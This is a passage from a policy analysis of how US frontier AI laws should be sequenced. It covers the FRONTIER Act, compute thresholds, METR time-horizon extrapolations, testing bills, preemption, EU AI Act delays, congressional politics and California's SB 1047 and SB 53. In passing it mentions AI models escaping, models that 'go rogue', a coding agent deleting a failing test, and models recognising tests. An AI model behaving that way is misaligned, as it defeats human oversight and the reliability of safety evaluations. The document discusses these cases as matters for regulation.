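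If anything, the emergency power comes too early. From the day the bill became law, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model, but the confidential channels for reporting incidents and internal risks may not open for another 180 days. Until then, the Secretary would have to rely on newspapers, the intelligence agencies and whatever companies chose to share. Having the power is still better than not having it, since an emergency could happen in the first month.

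### How far models could move while the deadlines run

Each of these delays would matter less if models stood still. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that the time horizons of AI models are doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If that trend continues, the growth over t months is

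growth = 2^(t ÷ 3.6)

A period of 180 days is about 5.9 months, so the formula gives 2^1.64, or roughly a threefold increase. The table applies the formula to the deadlines in the FRONTIER Act and to the three years for which the sponsors' earlier draft would have blocked state laws. The last column uses a doubling time of seven months, the average from 2019 to 2025 in METR's original data.

| Time since enactment | What happens | Growth, doubling every 3.6 months | Growth, doubling every 7 months |
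|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | Rules for frameworks and IVOs are due | 3-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 1 year | Frameworks are due, and developers must have hired auditors | 10-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 2 years | The first review of the coverage thresholds is due | 100-fold | 11-fold |
| 3 years | The draft's block on state laws would have ended | 1,000-fold | 35-fold |

In November the best public models had a horizon of up to 27 hours. If it grew at the faster trend from then, it would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, when the frameworks were due. By the first threshold review it would be about 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

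This calculation extrapolates a trend, and there are good reasons to doubt that the trend will hold or that it measures what legislators care about. METR mostly tests software tasks whose answers a computer can check. When it asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A 50% success rate is also far too low for most work. Nor does a horizon 100 times longer make a model 100 times more dangerous. Much of the worry about biological weapons, for example, concerns what a model knows and how well it explains it.

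The data are weakest for long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an earlier version of the measure, had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. The trend also shifts somewhat with the choice of tasks.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's figures with what OpenAI and Google report about AI's work inside their own companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would lower the starting point but not change the growth rate, so it would not affect the table. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, which means horizons for real work are growing more slowly than the faster column suggests.

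Forecasters who know the data well have trouble with it too. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the forecast already looked much too conservative. November's figure of 27 hours comes from harder tasks, so the guess can't be checked exactly, but it doesn't look bad.

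A statute shouldn't rest on any one of these numbers. But even on the slower trend, horizons would grow 11-fold between one threshold review and the next. Rules that depend on capabilities, such as which tests a developer must run, therefore need short deadlines. A duty to register or to report an escape can be reviewed less often because it doesn't become outdated in the same way.

### Disclosure first

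Starting with disclosure, as California did, is the easiest order to defend, because publishing a safety plan costs a large company little and does no great harm if the fear behind the requirement turns out to be wrong. Legislators also learn what companies already do before telling them what to do. Later laws can build on the first, as New York's and Illinois's did on California's. Bullock notes that parts of the federal draft repeat California's disclosure provisions almost word for word.

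The main objection is that legislators may learn very little from the documents. According to Bullock, Elon Musk's company xAI complies with California's law by publishing a framework that describes its precautions only briefly and in general terms, and the state has no realistic way to make it write a better one. If later standards are supposed to be based on evidence from these disclosures, the companies with the weakest practices can provide the least of it. A federal agency with the power to set a framework's minimum content could address this, which is one reason to include that power in the law from the start.

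### Voluntary testing, made binding later

Governments can also begin with voluntary testing, which needs no statute and so can start at once. It lets officials hire staff and try out methods before anything depends on the results. Companies may also be more open with testers who can't punish them.

Britain has the longest record of testing AI models under voluntary agreements. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models, and Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute. In 2024 the institute and its American counterpart tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. This approach has given Britain real access to models and a staff of specialists that most governments lack.

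The binding stage has been much slower to arrive. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. Labour won the election and repeated the commitment in the King's Speech that July, but by the end of 2025 it had not introduced a bill, and Britain still relied on agreements. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing a report on its safety tests. That August, 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking a safety commitment over this, but British law set no penalty for doing so.

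The US government followed the same sequence in June 2026, but moved faster. President Trump's executive order set up voluntary reviews of new models. Less than two weeks later, Bullock recounts, the administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from everyone. The decision may have been right, but officials used a power meant for other purposes, and the company had no procedure for contesting their reasons. A government that has only voluntary arrangements is likely to improvise when it becomes alarmed.

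A statute could make voluntary safeguards binding automatically after a set period. For example, testing could become compulsory 18 months after enactment unless the legislature votes to postpone it. Companies would then have a reason to help design workable tests during the voluntary period, and the requirement would take effect without another vote.

### Compulsory testing that informs later law

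Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would skip the voluntary stage. Their bill, S. 2938, follows the order in which safeguards depend on one another more closely than any other proposal. It first creates the legal power to compel developers, then uses that power to get access to their models, and leaves standards until there are test results. According to the bill tracker Legisletter's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over any material requested, including code, training data and weights. A developer that refused, or that released a model without taking part, would pay at least $1 million a day.

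The programme would run classified tests, use the strongest known methods to bypass a model's safeguards, and bring in outside assessors. Within 360 days the Secretary of Energy would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with proposals on standards or licensing, and update it at least once a year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

According to that summary, though, developers have to take part in the tests but don't have to pass them. A model that did very well at planning an attack could still go on sale, as it could under a law that only required testing. The bill would also gather the weights of the most capable American models in one department, making it a very attractive target for spies. The department could reduce that risk by testing models on the developers' premises, but then it would depend on them for equipment and cooperation.

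Ninety days is also very little time to build such a programme, although the Department of Energy's national laboratories already have experience of classified weapons work. Bullock argues more generally that the federal government should start building expertise now, because serious regulation may become necessary within a few years and nobody can assemble the people for it in "a matter of days or even months". The House Science Committee's bill would similarly set up an AI security centre first, with most of the duties on developers coming later.

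S. 2938 has not moved since the Senate referred it to committee in September 2025. Even if it passed, Congress would have to pass a second law to turn the plan into standards. A drafter could reduce the risk of that law never passing by letting the department impose interim safeguards on a model that failed a test. The safeguards would expire after a year or two unless Congress confirmed them.

### Duties triggered by capabilities

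Another approach is to agree on safeguards now and apply them only when a model reaches a certain capability. Companies already make such promises in their frameworks, and policy researchers call them if-then commitments. They are attractive because people who disagree about what AI will be able to do can still agree on them. A legislator who thinks AI will never help a novice make a pathogen loses nothing by voting for strict safeguards that apply only if it does.

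Such a duty works only if somebody measures the capability reliably and in time. Suppose, for illustration, that a model becomes dangerous at a horizon of 100 hours and that the necessary security takes six months to build. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it roughly triples in six, so the law has to require the work to start when the horizon reaches about 32 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, the model that surprised Cotra, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66, so an official couldn't have said whether it had crossed the 32-hour line. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom, a difference of about 13 months of progress on the faster trend.

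Legislators could partly make up for poor measurement by setting the trigger for safeguards early and making developers prove that their models haven't reached it. This shifts the burden of uncertainty to the company, which has the best data. Some harmless models would then need expensive safeguards, so the approach suits measures that a company would eventually need anyway, such as better security for its model weights.

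### A pause until a regulator exists

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would stop advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules. An earlier U.S. Senate bill from Sanders, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214, 2026), would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres, including sites already under construction. Work could resume only after Congress had passed laws under which the federal government reviews and approves AI products before release.

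The best argument for starting with a pause is that the industry would then need the rules as badly as anyone, as waste companies did when Congress set deadlines for the EPA. In any other order, companies keep building while officials write the rules, so a company that dislikes the rules gains from each month of delay. A pause would also give officials time to catch up with the evidence, if it really stopped progress.

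S. 4214 would stop only part of AI development. Developers could keep training models in their existing data centres, and better methods would let them do more with the same chips. The bill does more to restrict companies that might build abroad instead. It would ban exports of AI chips for data centres in any country without comparable laws, which at present probably means every country.

The conditions for lifting the moratorium cover much more than safety. Congress would also have to prevent job losses from AI, share the industry's wealth with the public, ensure that new data centres don't raise electricity bills or worsen climate change, and give nearby communities the power to reject them. One of the new laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly. Even if Congress created an excellent safety regulator, a dispute over electricity bills could keep the ban in place. People who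 want slower construction for all of those reasons may not mind. But the moratorium would be a better way to get a regulator if approval before release were its only condition.

### Preemption decides which government goes first

Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, affects the order in which safeguards are introduced, though people usually discuss it as a question of who should regulate. It can stop states from adding further safeguards while Congress is still working on the first ones.

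The Great American AI Act, the draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June, would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Ball (2025) calls such a period a "three-year national learning period" in his own draft statute, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*. Opponents usually understate the case for such a pause. A developer can't easily train a separate model for each state, so one badly drafted state law can set the rules for the whole country. A pause would let Congress see how federal disclosure works before fifty legislatures add to it.

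Bullock would accept losing the three existing state laws in exchange for a stronger federal version of the same duties. His main objection is that the draft would also have blocked whatever the states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, when the risks may be clearer and voters more worried. California, New York and Illinois meant their laws as foundations for later ones. Because states have found it much easier than Congress to pass laws on frontier AI, he fears that the country could be stuck with a framework designed in 2026. On METR's faster trend, the length of tasks AI can complete would double ten times in those three years.

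Nobody could say exactly which laws the draft would have blocked. The phrase "specifically regulating" appears in no existing preemption statute. Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law does and not only at how the state describes it, as the Supreme Court did in *National Meat Association v. Harris*. Federal law barred states from adding their own rules for slaughterhouses, so California had banned the sale of certain meat instead. The court treated the sales ban as a rule for slaughterhouses and struck it down. Courts might similarly strike down a state law about children's use of chatbots if a company could comply only by training its model differently.

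Brad Carson, the president of ARI, told Roll Call that the draft turned the "current floor" of state law into a "federal ceiling". The alternative is a federal floor, which sets a minimum and lets states require more. The federal minimum wage, for example, is $7.25 an hour, and many states set theirs well above it. Developers would reply that paying a higher wage in one state is simple, while satisfying several auditors with different methods is expensive and may not make anyone safer. A floor could meet that objection if each state had to accept the federal audit and could add requirements only for what it didn't cover.

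The FRONTIER Act's block on state laws is narrower than the draft's, but permanent. It covers disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. A summary from Rep. Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. State attorneys general could receive the federal reports and sue to enforce many of the bill's duties. On its face, the bill still lets a state set a safety standard, such as a duty to keep a working off switch, but the state couldn't require the developer to report on the switch or let an outsider inspect it. The bill would seem to allow the baseline standards in Newsom's plan for California but block the plan's independent testing.

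The timing of the bill's block on state laws is a bigger problem than its scope. The block has no start date, so it would take effect at once, while most of the federal duties would come later. If Congress passed the bill on 1 March 2027, California could no longer make a large developer publish and follow a framework, and the federal duty to do so would not begin until 1 March 2028. For up to a year, the largest developers would have fewer obligations than before Congress acted. Illinois's audits, due to start on 1 January 2028, would never begin.

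A court might soften this, because the bill forbids states to adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations", and California could argue that its obligations are not new. But the sponsors' summary suggests the opposite reading, and a company that wanted to stop complying would cite it. Congress could avoid the dispute by having each part of the block take effect when the matching federal duty does, and end if a court strikes that duty down.

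### What happened to Europe's timetable

The EU is the only large jurisdiction to have tried a long staged timetable for AI. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the bans on unacceptable uses applied from February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models from August 2025. Most of the remaining rules, including those for many high-risk systems, were to follow in August 2026.

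After the standards bodies also missed an extended deadline in August 2025, the EU postponed the rules for most high-risk systems to December 2027 and those for AI built into products such as machinery to August 2028. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) announced Parliament's approval of the change in mid-June 2026. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's final approval on 29 June, less than five weeks before the old deadline. Companies that had gambled on a delay saved money, while those that had spent two years preparing for the old deadline got no reward for it.

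The delay has not solved the original problem, since only one of the standards, on quality management, was out by October. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give the EU more time, because the law's requirements for high-risk systems are still too demanding. Supporters of strict rules dislike the delay for the opposite reason, but they share the complaint that the EU changed the date and left most of the substance alone.

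The duties for frontier models started on time, even though they also lacked formal standards, which the Commission had not even requested by October 2026. The EU had a substitute in the Code of Practice, although the code was late. So a legislature can set a firm date for a duty if it also arranges something for companies to follow until standards are ready. If the duty has to wait for a consensus standard, the slowest committee determines when it starts. There is little evidence yet on whether the frontier duties make anyone safer, since the Commission could impose fines only from August 2026.

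### How much evidence should come first?

The release of GPT-2 gives some support to people who want more evidence before regulation. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of the model, which could write passable paragraphs, because it feared misuse. It released the full version that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. If a legislature had banned machines that write convincing text in the spring of 2019, the ban would have covered something harmless and might have taken years to repeal. Newsom made a similar demand for evidence when he vetoed SB 1047.

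Their opponents point to tobacco. The evidence linking smoking to lung cancer was strong by the 1950s, but cigarette companies spent decades asking for more research. In 1969, an executive at one of them wrote that "doubt is our product". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a high bar for evidence favours whoever controls the evidence. It recommends that governments begin with rules that produce evidence, such as duties to document and report risks. That argument applies well to frontier AI, where companies decide which tests outsiders hear about, but it doesn't show that the benefits of any particular safeguard outweigh its drawbacks.

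An example with invented figures helps to separate two parts of the dispute. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 billion a year. There is an even chance that it prevents $10 billion of expected harm a year, and an even chance that it prevents only $0.1 billion. After a year of study, everyone will know which. Over ten years, the choices come out like this:

| Choice | Expected net benefit over ten years |
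|---|---|
| Wait a year, then require the safeguard only if it works | $36 billion |
| Require it now, and repeal it after a year if it doesn't work | $39 billion |
| Require it now, with no chance of repeal | $30.5 billion |

Acting early beats waiting only if legislators can undo a mistake. Someone who doubts that Congress would repeal a bad law can therefore reasonably ask for more evidence than someone who trusts it to, even if they agree about the risk. Collingridge took much the same view of technology in general. Because nobody can foresee its effects, he wanted decisions whose mistakes people could detect and correct easily. An expiry date makes a safeguard easier to undo, but the safeguard may then lapse when people need it.

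The example assumes that the evidence will arrive after a year whatever the legislature does. If it arrives only because a law gives officials access, a legislature that waits will know no more next year than it does now. The example also assumes that a country can absorb the harm and make up the loss in later years. A country could not recover from a large enough catastrophe, which is a reason to accept some safeguards that might turn out to be unnecessary.

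The amount of evidence needed to justify a safeguard should depend on the measure. A legislature can justify a right to inspect models, a duty to report model escapes and a budget for testing staff on what is already known, because these measures are easy to reverse and provide the evidence and staff needed for later ones. Compulsory tests can follow as soon as there are people to run them, with temporary safeguards for models that do badly. Licensed assessors should come after officials have seen enough test results to tell a good method from a poor one. A rule that no model may be sold without approval requires the most evidence, because the regulator would need a pass mark it could defend in court.

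## Is the obstacle technical or political?

These definitions, thresholds and deadlines suggest that Congress can draft AI legislation but lacks the votes to pass it. The draft that Obernolte and Trahan published in June 2026 ran to 269 pages, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Few of them could have read enough by then to object to its definitions, but the three-year block on state laws was easy to find and oppose.

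If bills fail for lack of votes, better drafting will achieve little, and the November elections may achieve a lot. But if lawmakers can't define what they want to regulate, even a Congress that favors regulation will pass something vague or hand the hard questions to an agency that can't answer them either.

### How the Senate talks stalled

Several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten human existence. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) then reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week.

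On 14 September President Trump called the issue a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). The next day House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies "can self-regulate" and that a moratorium would make the country lose its lead over China. Johnson, who as Speaker largely controls what the House votes on, reportedly planned no action before a recess that would last until after the election (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Representatives Trahan and Don Beyer led a bipartisan appeal for House leaders to act immediately (Office of Representative Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026), but Johnson kept to his timetable. By 29 September the Senate talks had also stalled. "We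 don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill," Ted Cruz said (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

Trump and Johnson were not objecting to anyone's definition of a frontier model, and no redrafting would have won them over. But Trump's administration is willing to control AI companies. It used export controls to force a model off the market in June. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October the administration unveiled a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence, which began work on incident reporting at its first meeting. In his September post, Trump wrote that the government already had "tremendous" power over the companies. He seems to object mainly to Congress limiting how he uses that power. A precise statute would limit him more than a vague one,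 so better drafting could harden his opposition.

The senators' disagreement is harder to classify as technical or political. Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI supported their talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the result would let the industry police itself. The negotiators were discussing a duty to take reasonable steps against catastrophe, which would be self-policing if the developer decided what was reasonable but strict regulation if a sceptical official did. Some of the distrust was political, but some arose because the wording of the duty was unfinished.

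### Campaign money

AI companies and their investors put large sums into the 2026 elections, mostly through super PACs, which may spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. These groups spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its biggest donors. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

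The two networks, Leading the Future and Public First, fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, out of $50.7 million that the two networks spent on all the primaries. Bores came second. The money spent against him may have kept him out of Congress, but it didn't elect an opponent of regulation, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

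The general election went worse for the industry. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Shortly before the vote, Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future started with about $100 million and finished with just over $20 million. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

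Election results don't show whether the spending deterred legislators, though. A legislator who saw $8.1 million spent on attacks on Bores may have quietly decided not to sponsor a bill. Thomas Massie, a Republican leaving the House, thinks the industry's influence extends beyond any one race. "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," he wrote, as quoted in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). But AI money funded both sides in 2026, and the side that wanted more regulation spent more in the Bores race.

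### The new Congress

Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January 2027. The morning after the vote, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) put their likely maximum at 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. The table compares those figures with the votes a bill needs if every member votes.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats, at most | Republicans needed if no Democrat defects |
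|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 261 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 261 | 29 |

Winning the votes of four Republican senators is realistic. Josh Hawley already has a testing bill, and John Kennedy has one for a kill switch. Overriding a veto would be much harder, so Trump's position matters nearly as much as it did before the election. Democrats can pass some budget measures in the Senate with a simple majority, and might fund a testing centre that way. But the rules for those measures exclude provisions that have little to do with the budget, such as a duty to report escapes.

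Democrats also disagree with one another, contrary to the table's assumption. Irwin, Hashim and Ford expect them to fracture because many different types of Democrats won and they have little consensus on AI (*Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, 2026). Sanders, who caucuses with the party, wants a pause. Trahan wants audits and outside verification, and she argues that the party can't wait until 2028 to deliver (*Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, 2026). Her FRONTIER Act started with only five cosponsors besides Obernolte (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026), and some Democrats still dislike its block on state laws.

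Voters have not settled the question for lawmakers. Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside local races and ballot measures, while The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* credits the result partly to anxiety about AI and technology. Newsweek cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. That figure must include both people who would halt all data centre construction and people who would be content with a published safety plan, so it doesn't show majority support for any specific provision.

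### Which committee gets the bill?

Congress could also fail to pass a law that most of its members want, because they can't agree on who should write it. The FRONTIER Act assigns regulation to the Commerce Department, the Lieu–Moran kill-switch bill to Homeland Security, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill to the Energy Department. Different committees oversee those departments, so choosing a regulator also shifts power within Congress.

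On 19 November Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, proposed a select committee on AI with the "power and resources" to help the Senate keep pace. He made the proposal in a letter to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen about the race for majority leader (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Keith's *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (2026) reports that Ben Ray Luján had called for a bipartisan version in September. Senator Gallego's office describes a third proposal, for a committee covering issues from national security to children, elections and energy use. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were still debating how best to proceed.

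Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Ron Wyden, the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, both objected to a select committee. They belong to different parties, so the dispute doesn't follow the usual divide between supporters of strict and light regulation. Senior members of existing committees have an obvious reason to protect their jurisdiction, but they also have a fair argument that their staff already know the agencies and the older laws that an AI statute would have to fit.

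The proposals differ in how much power the new committee would have. Most select committees can hold hearings but can't send a bill to the floor, and Hickenlooper wants his to "complement" the existing committees. If his could only hold hearings, bills would stay with those committees. Senator Elissa Slotkin instead wants a joint committee of both chambers, modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of 1946, which could write bills and send them to the floor. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026) makes a similar case for dealing with automated AI research. A committee with that much power could move quickly, but other committees would have to give up some of theirs, which they rarely do. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission found that the Department of Homeland Security answered to 88 committees and subcommittees and urged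 Congress to consolidate them, but ten years later the department answered to even more.

In the House, George Whitesides, Beyer and the Republican Nathaniel Moran are starting an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. A caucus is an informal group, so it can gather support for a bill but can't advance one.

### Disputes among people who wanted to act

The best evidence that the obstacle is technical comes from decisions made after a law had passed. After the EU passed its AI Act, the experts writing the Act's Code of Practice left each developer to decide how much risk is acceptable. Industry pressure helped to delay the Act's high-risk rules, but it doesn't explain why the code left that decision to developers.

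Trump's June order on frontier models needed no votes either. The administration could have chosen any definition it liked, but it left the definition to the NSA. Officials may have preferred to keep their discretion, so this is weaker evidence than Europe's that the obstacle is technical.

The kill switch is the closest thing Congress has to a measure that everybody supports. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, backs one for models that "go rogue", Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*. Kennedy's version would leave the switch with the companies, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, while Lieu and Moran would let the government order a shutdown. Who controls the switch is a political choice that a vote can settle. But even if a majority agreed on a switch,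 lawmakers would still have to define when a model has gone rogue, including whether a coding agent that deletes a failing test should trigger it.

The dispute in California over whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack exposed the best-known drafting failure in US frontier AI law. That failure was partly political, because legislators had deliberately narrowed SB 53's definition of an incident as part of a bargain.

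### SB 1047 and SB 53

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. Scott Wiener wrote both bills, and Democrats held large majorities in the legislature throughout. Because the author, the governor and the ruling party stayed the same, the other things that changed are easier to identify.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Over 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue |
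| Level of safety | Reasonable care, and no release with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | The developer follows its own published framework |
| Off switch | Required before training | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% for repeat violations that cause or threaten harm | $1 million per violation |

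For a model that cost $1 billion in computing power, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $100 million to $1 million.

Newsom's main objection in his veto message was to the bill's coverage. He wrote that it covered models based on their cost and size, regardless of whether anyone was using them in a high-risk setting, and that smaller models might prove just as dangerous. Both objections also apply to SB 53, which he signed. It uses the same compute threshold, adds a test of the company's size, and still doesn't take the setting into account. If the definition had been the obstacle, he should have vetoed SB 53 as well. A more charitable explanation is that he could accept a crude threshold once it triggered only light duties, but that would mean the obstacle was the duties in the earlier bill.

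Some of the dropped duties were hard to define, especially the ban on releasing a model that poses an "unreasonable risk". Technical difficulty explains those losses well, but it doesn't explain the loss of the audit, the shorter deadline or the larger fine, each of which any legislature can write in a sentence. Legislators had already included a larger fine and a requirement for outside evaluators in earlier drafts of SB 53, then removed them.

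The expert report that Newsom commissioned after the veto recommended disclosure, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and outside assessment. It made signing a disclosure law easier to defend politically, but it contained no new test that could show a model was safe.

Anthropic became more supportive of SB 1047 after it was redrafted, but OpenAI, Google and Meta stayed opposed. In July 2024 Anthropic asked for specific changes, such as limits on lawsuits before any harm had occurred. The legislature adopted many of them, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate frontier AI, an objection that no wording in a state bill could meet.

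In 2025 Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, Meta called it a positive step, and OpenAI asked the state to treat companies that followed federal or European rules as complying with state rules. By then the leading developers had promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and most had done so. The law mostly required large companies to keep publishing such frameworks.

Other politicians also changed position. Eight California Democrats in the US House had urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, and one of them, Ro Khanna, now proposes criminal penalties for building self-improving AI. Newsom recommended in November 2026 that the state set baseline safety standards. The science of testing had not become more reassuring since his veto, and models had become better at recognising tests. The summer's attacks had changed the politics, so his earlier demand for evidence looks more like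 a judgment about what the risk justified at the time than a fixed requirement.

### How vague wording and weak support feed each other

Opponents of a vague proposal can attack its worst reading. In 2024 the start-up investor Y Combinator warned that SB 1047 could send developers to prison for failing to anticipate misuse. Wiener answered that only lying to the state could bring a criminal charge, and amendments later removed that possibility too. But he had spent weeks denying something that clearer text would have ruled out. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has a worse problem, because critics are right that its text would outlaw models already on sale.

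Precise wording also creates opponents. A company with $510 million in revenue knows which side of a $500 million threshold it is on and can hire a lobbyist accordingly. A vague phrase like "reasonable steps" can hold a coalition together because each member imagines a different regulator applying it. That agreement tends to break down when somebody asks who the regulator will be, which is roughly what happened in the Senate.

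An opponent can also demand more precision than any law has. A senator who will accept only a numerical limit on catastrophic risk should, to be consistent, also reject negligence law and the rules for approving medicines. One way to judge such a demand is to check how much vagueness the same person accepts in clauses he likes. Supporters of the June draft accepted a block on state laws even though nobody could say how far the block reached, so they can't easily claim that "reasonable care" is too vague for a statute. The demand for precision is more convincing when the penalty is prison.

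### What would tell the explanations apart?

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has been in committee since September 2025, even though it avoids the hardest definition by not setting a pass mark. Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026 and didn't get one before the election. Difficulty with wording can't explain much of this delay. The wording for rules on testing, incident reports and published plans is at least good enough to start with, but Congress has lacked the votes to pass them. The European experience suggests that votes alone would not be enough to set a limit on acceptable risk.

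Events in 2027 could prove this judgment wrong. If a bill like Hawley and Blumenthal's gets a vote and fails because senators can't agree on which models it covers, the technical problem is larger than it now appears. Amendments to Trahan's revised bill will also be useful evidence, because legislators who are bargaining over a bill's strength change the fines, dates and revenue thresholds, while those who can't express what they want keep rewriting the same definition, as California's did with the safety standard in SB 1047. Another test is whether an opponent who objects to a particular phrase votes for the bill once that phrase is fixed.

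California will probably provide the clearest evidence of whether the obstacle is technical or political. Its incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised robust standards, his party controls the legislature, and four lawmakers have bills ready. Lawmakers may sensibly leave the thresholds for stopping a release to an agency, so the statute alone won't settle the question. But if that agency has money, staff and political support and still can't say which test result should stop a release, then opposition from companies and politicians was never the main reason earlier laws left out such a threshold.

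## How can expert testimony be made usable for drafting a bill?

Scientists can help with the wording of an AI bill, which is hard to get right even when legislators agree on what they want. Much expert advice isn't specific enough to help. For example, a witness may tell a committee that developers should test their models. If the committee agrees, a lawyer who has never tested a model then has to decide what "test" means.

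### Who writes a bill

In Congress, members and their staff decide what a bill should do, and lawyers in each chamber's Office of the Legislative Counsel usually write the text. The House office had about 50 attorneys in 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Legislative Counsel* (2014). The law requires them to stay impartial on policy and to treat members as a lawyer treats clients. Members don't have to use these lawyers, and can introduce text written by a company or campaign group.

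Experts have no direct access to the lawyers who draft bills. The Senate Office of the Legislative Counsel deals with the public only through senators, and the House Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Welcome to the Office of the Legislative Counsel* tells people with ideas for legislation to contact their representative. An expert who spots a mistake in a definition has to persuade a member's office to pass on the correction.

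Committee staff are usually a better audience for an expert than one junior member, who may wait a long time for a draft. The House lawyers who draft bills give priority to members reconciling the House and Senate versions of a bill, then to committees, then to members in charge of a floor debate, and then to everyone else.

Drafters also need to know whether a definition is complete, which scientists rarely think to specify. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel warns that "means" makes a definition complete, while "includes" leaves it open. If a bill says that "dangerous capability" means A and B, a court can't add C. Scientists tend to explain such terms with "such as" and a few examples, so the drafter has to find out whether anything else belongs on the list.

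### How experts reach legislators

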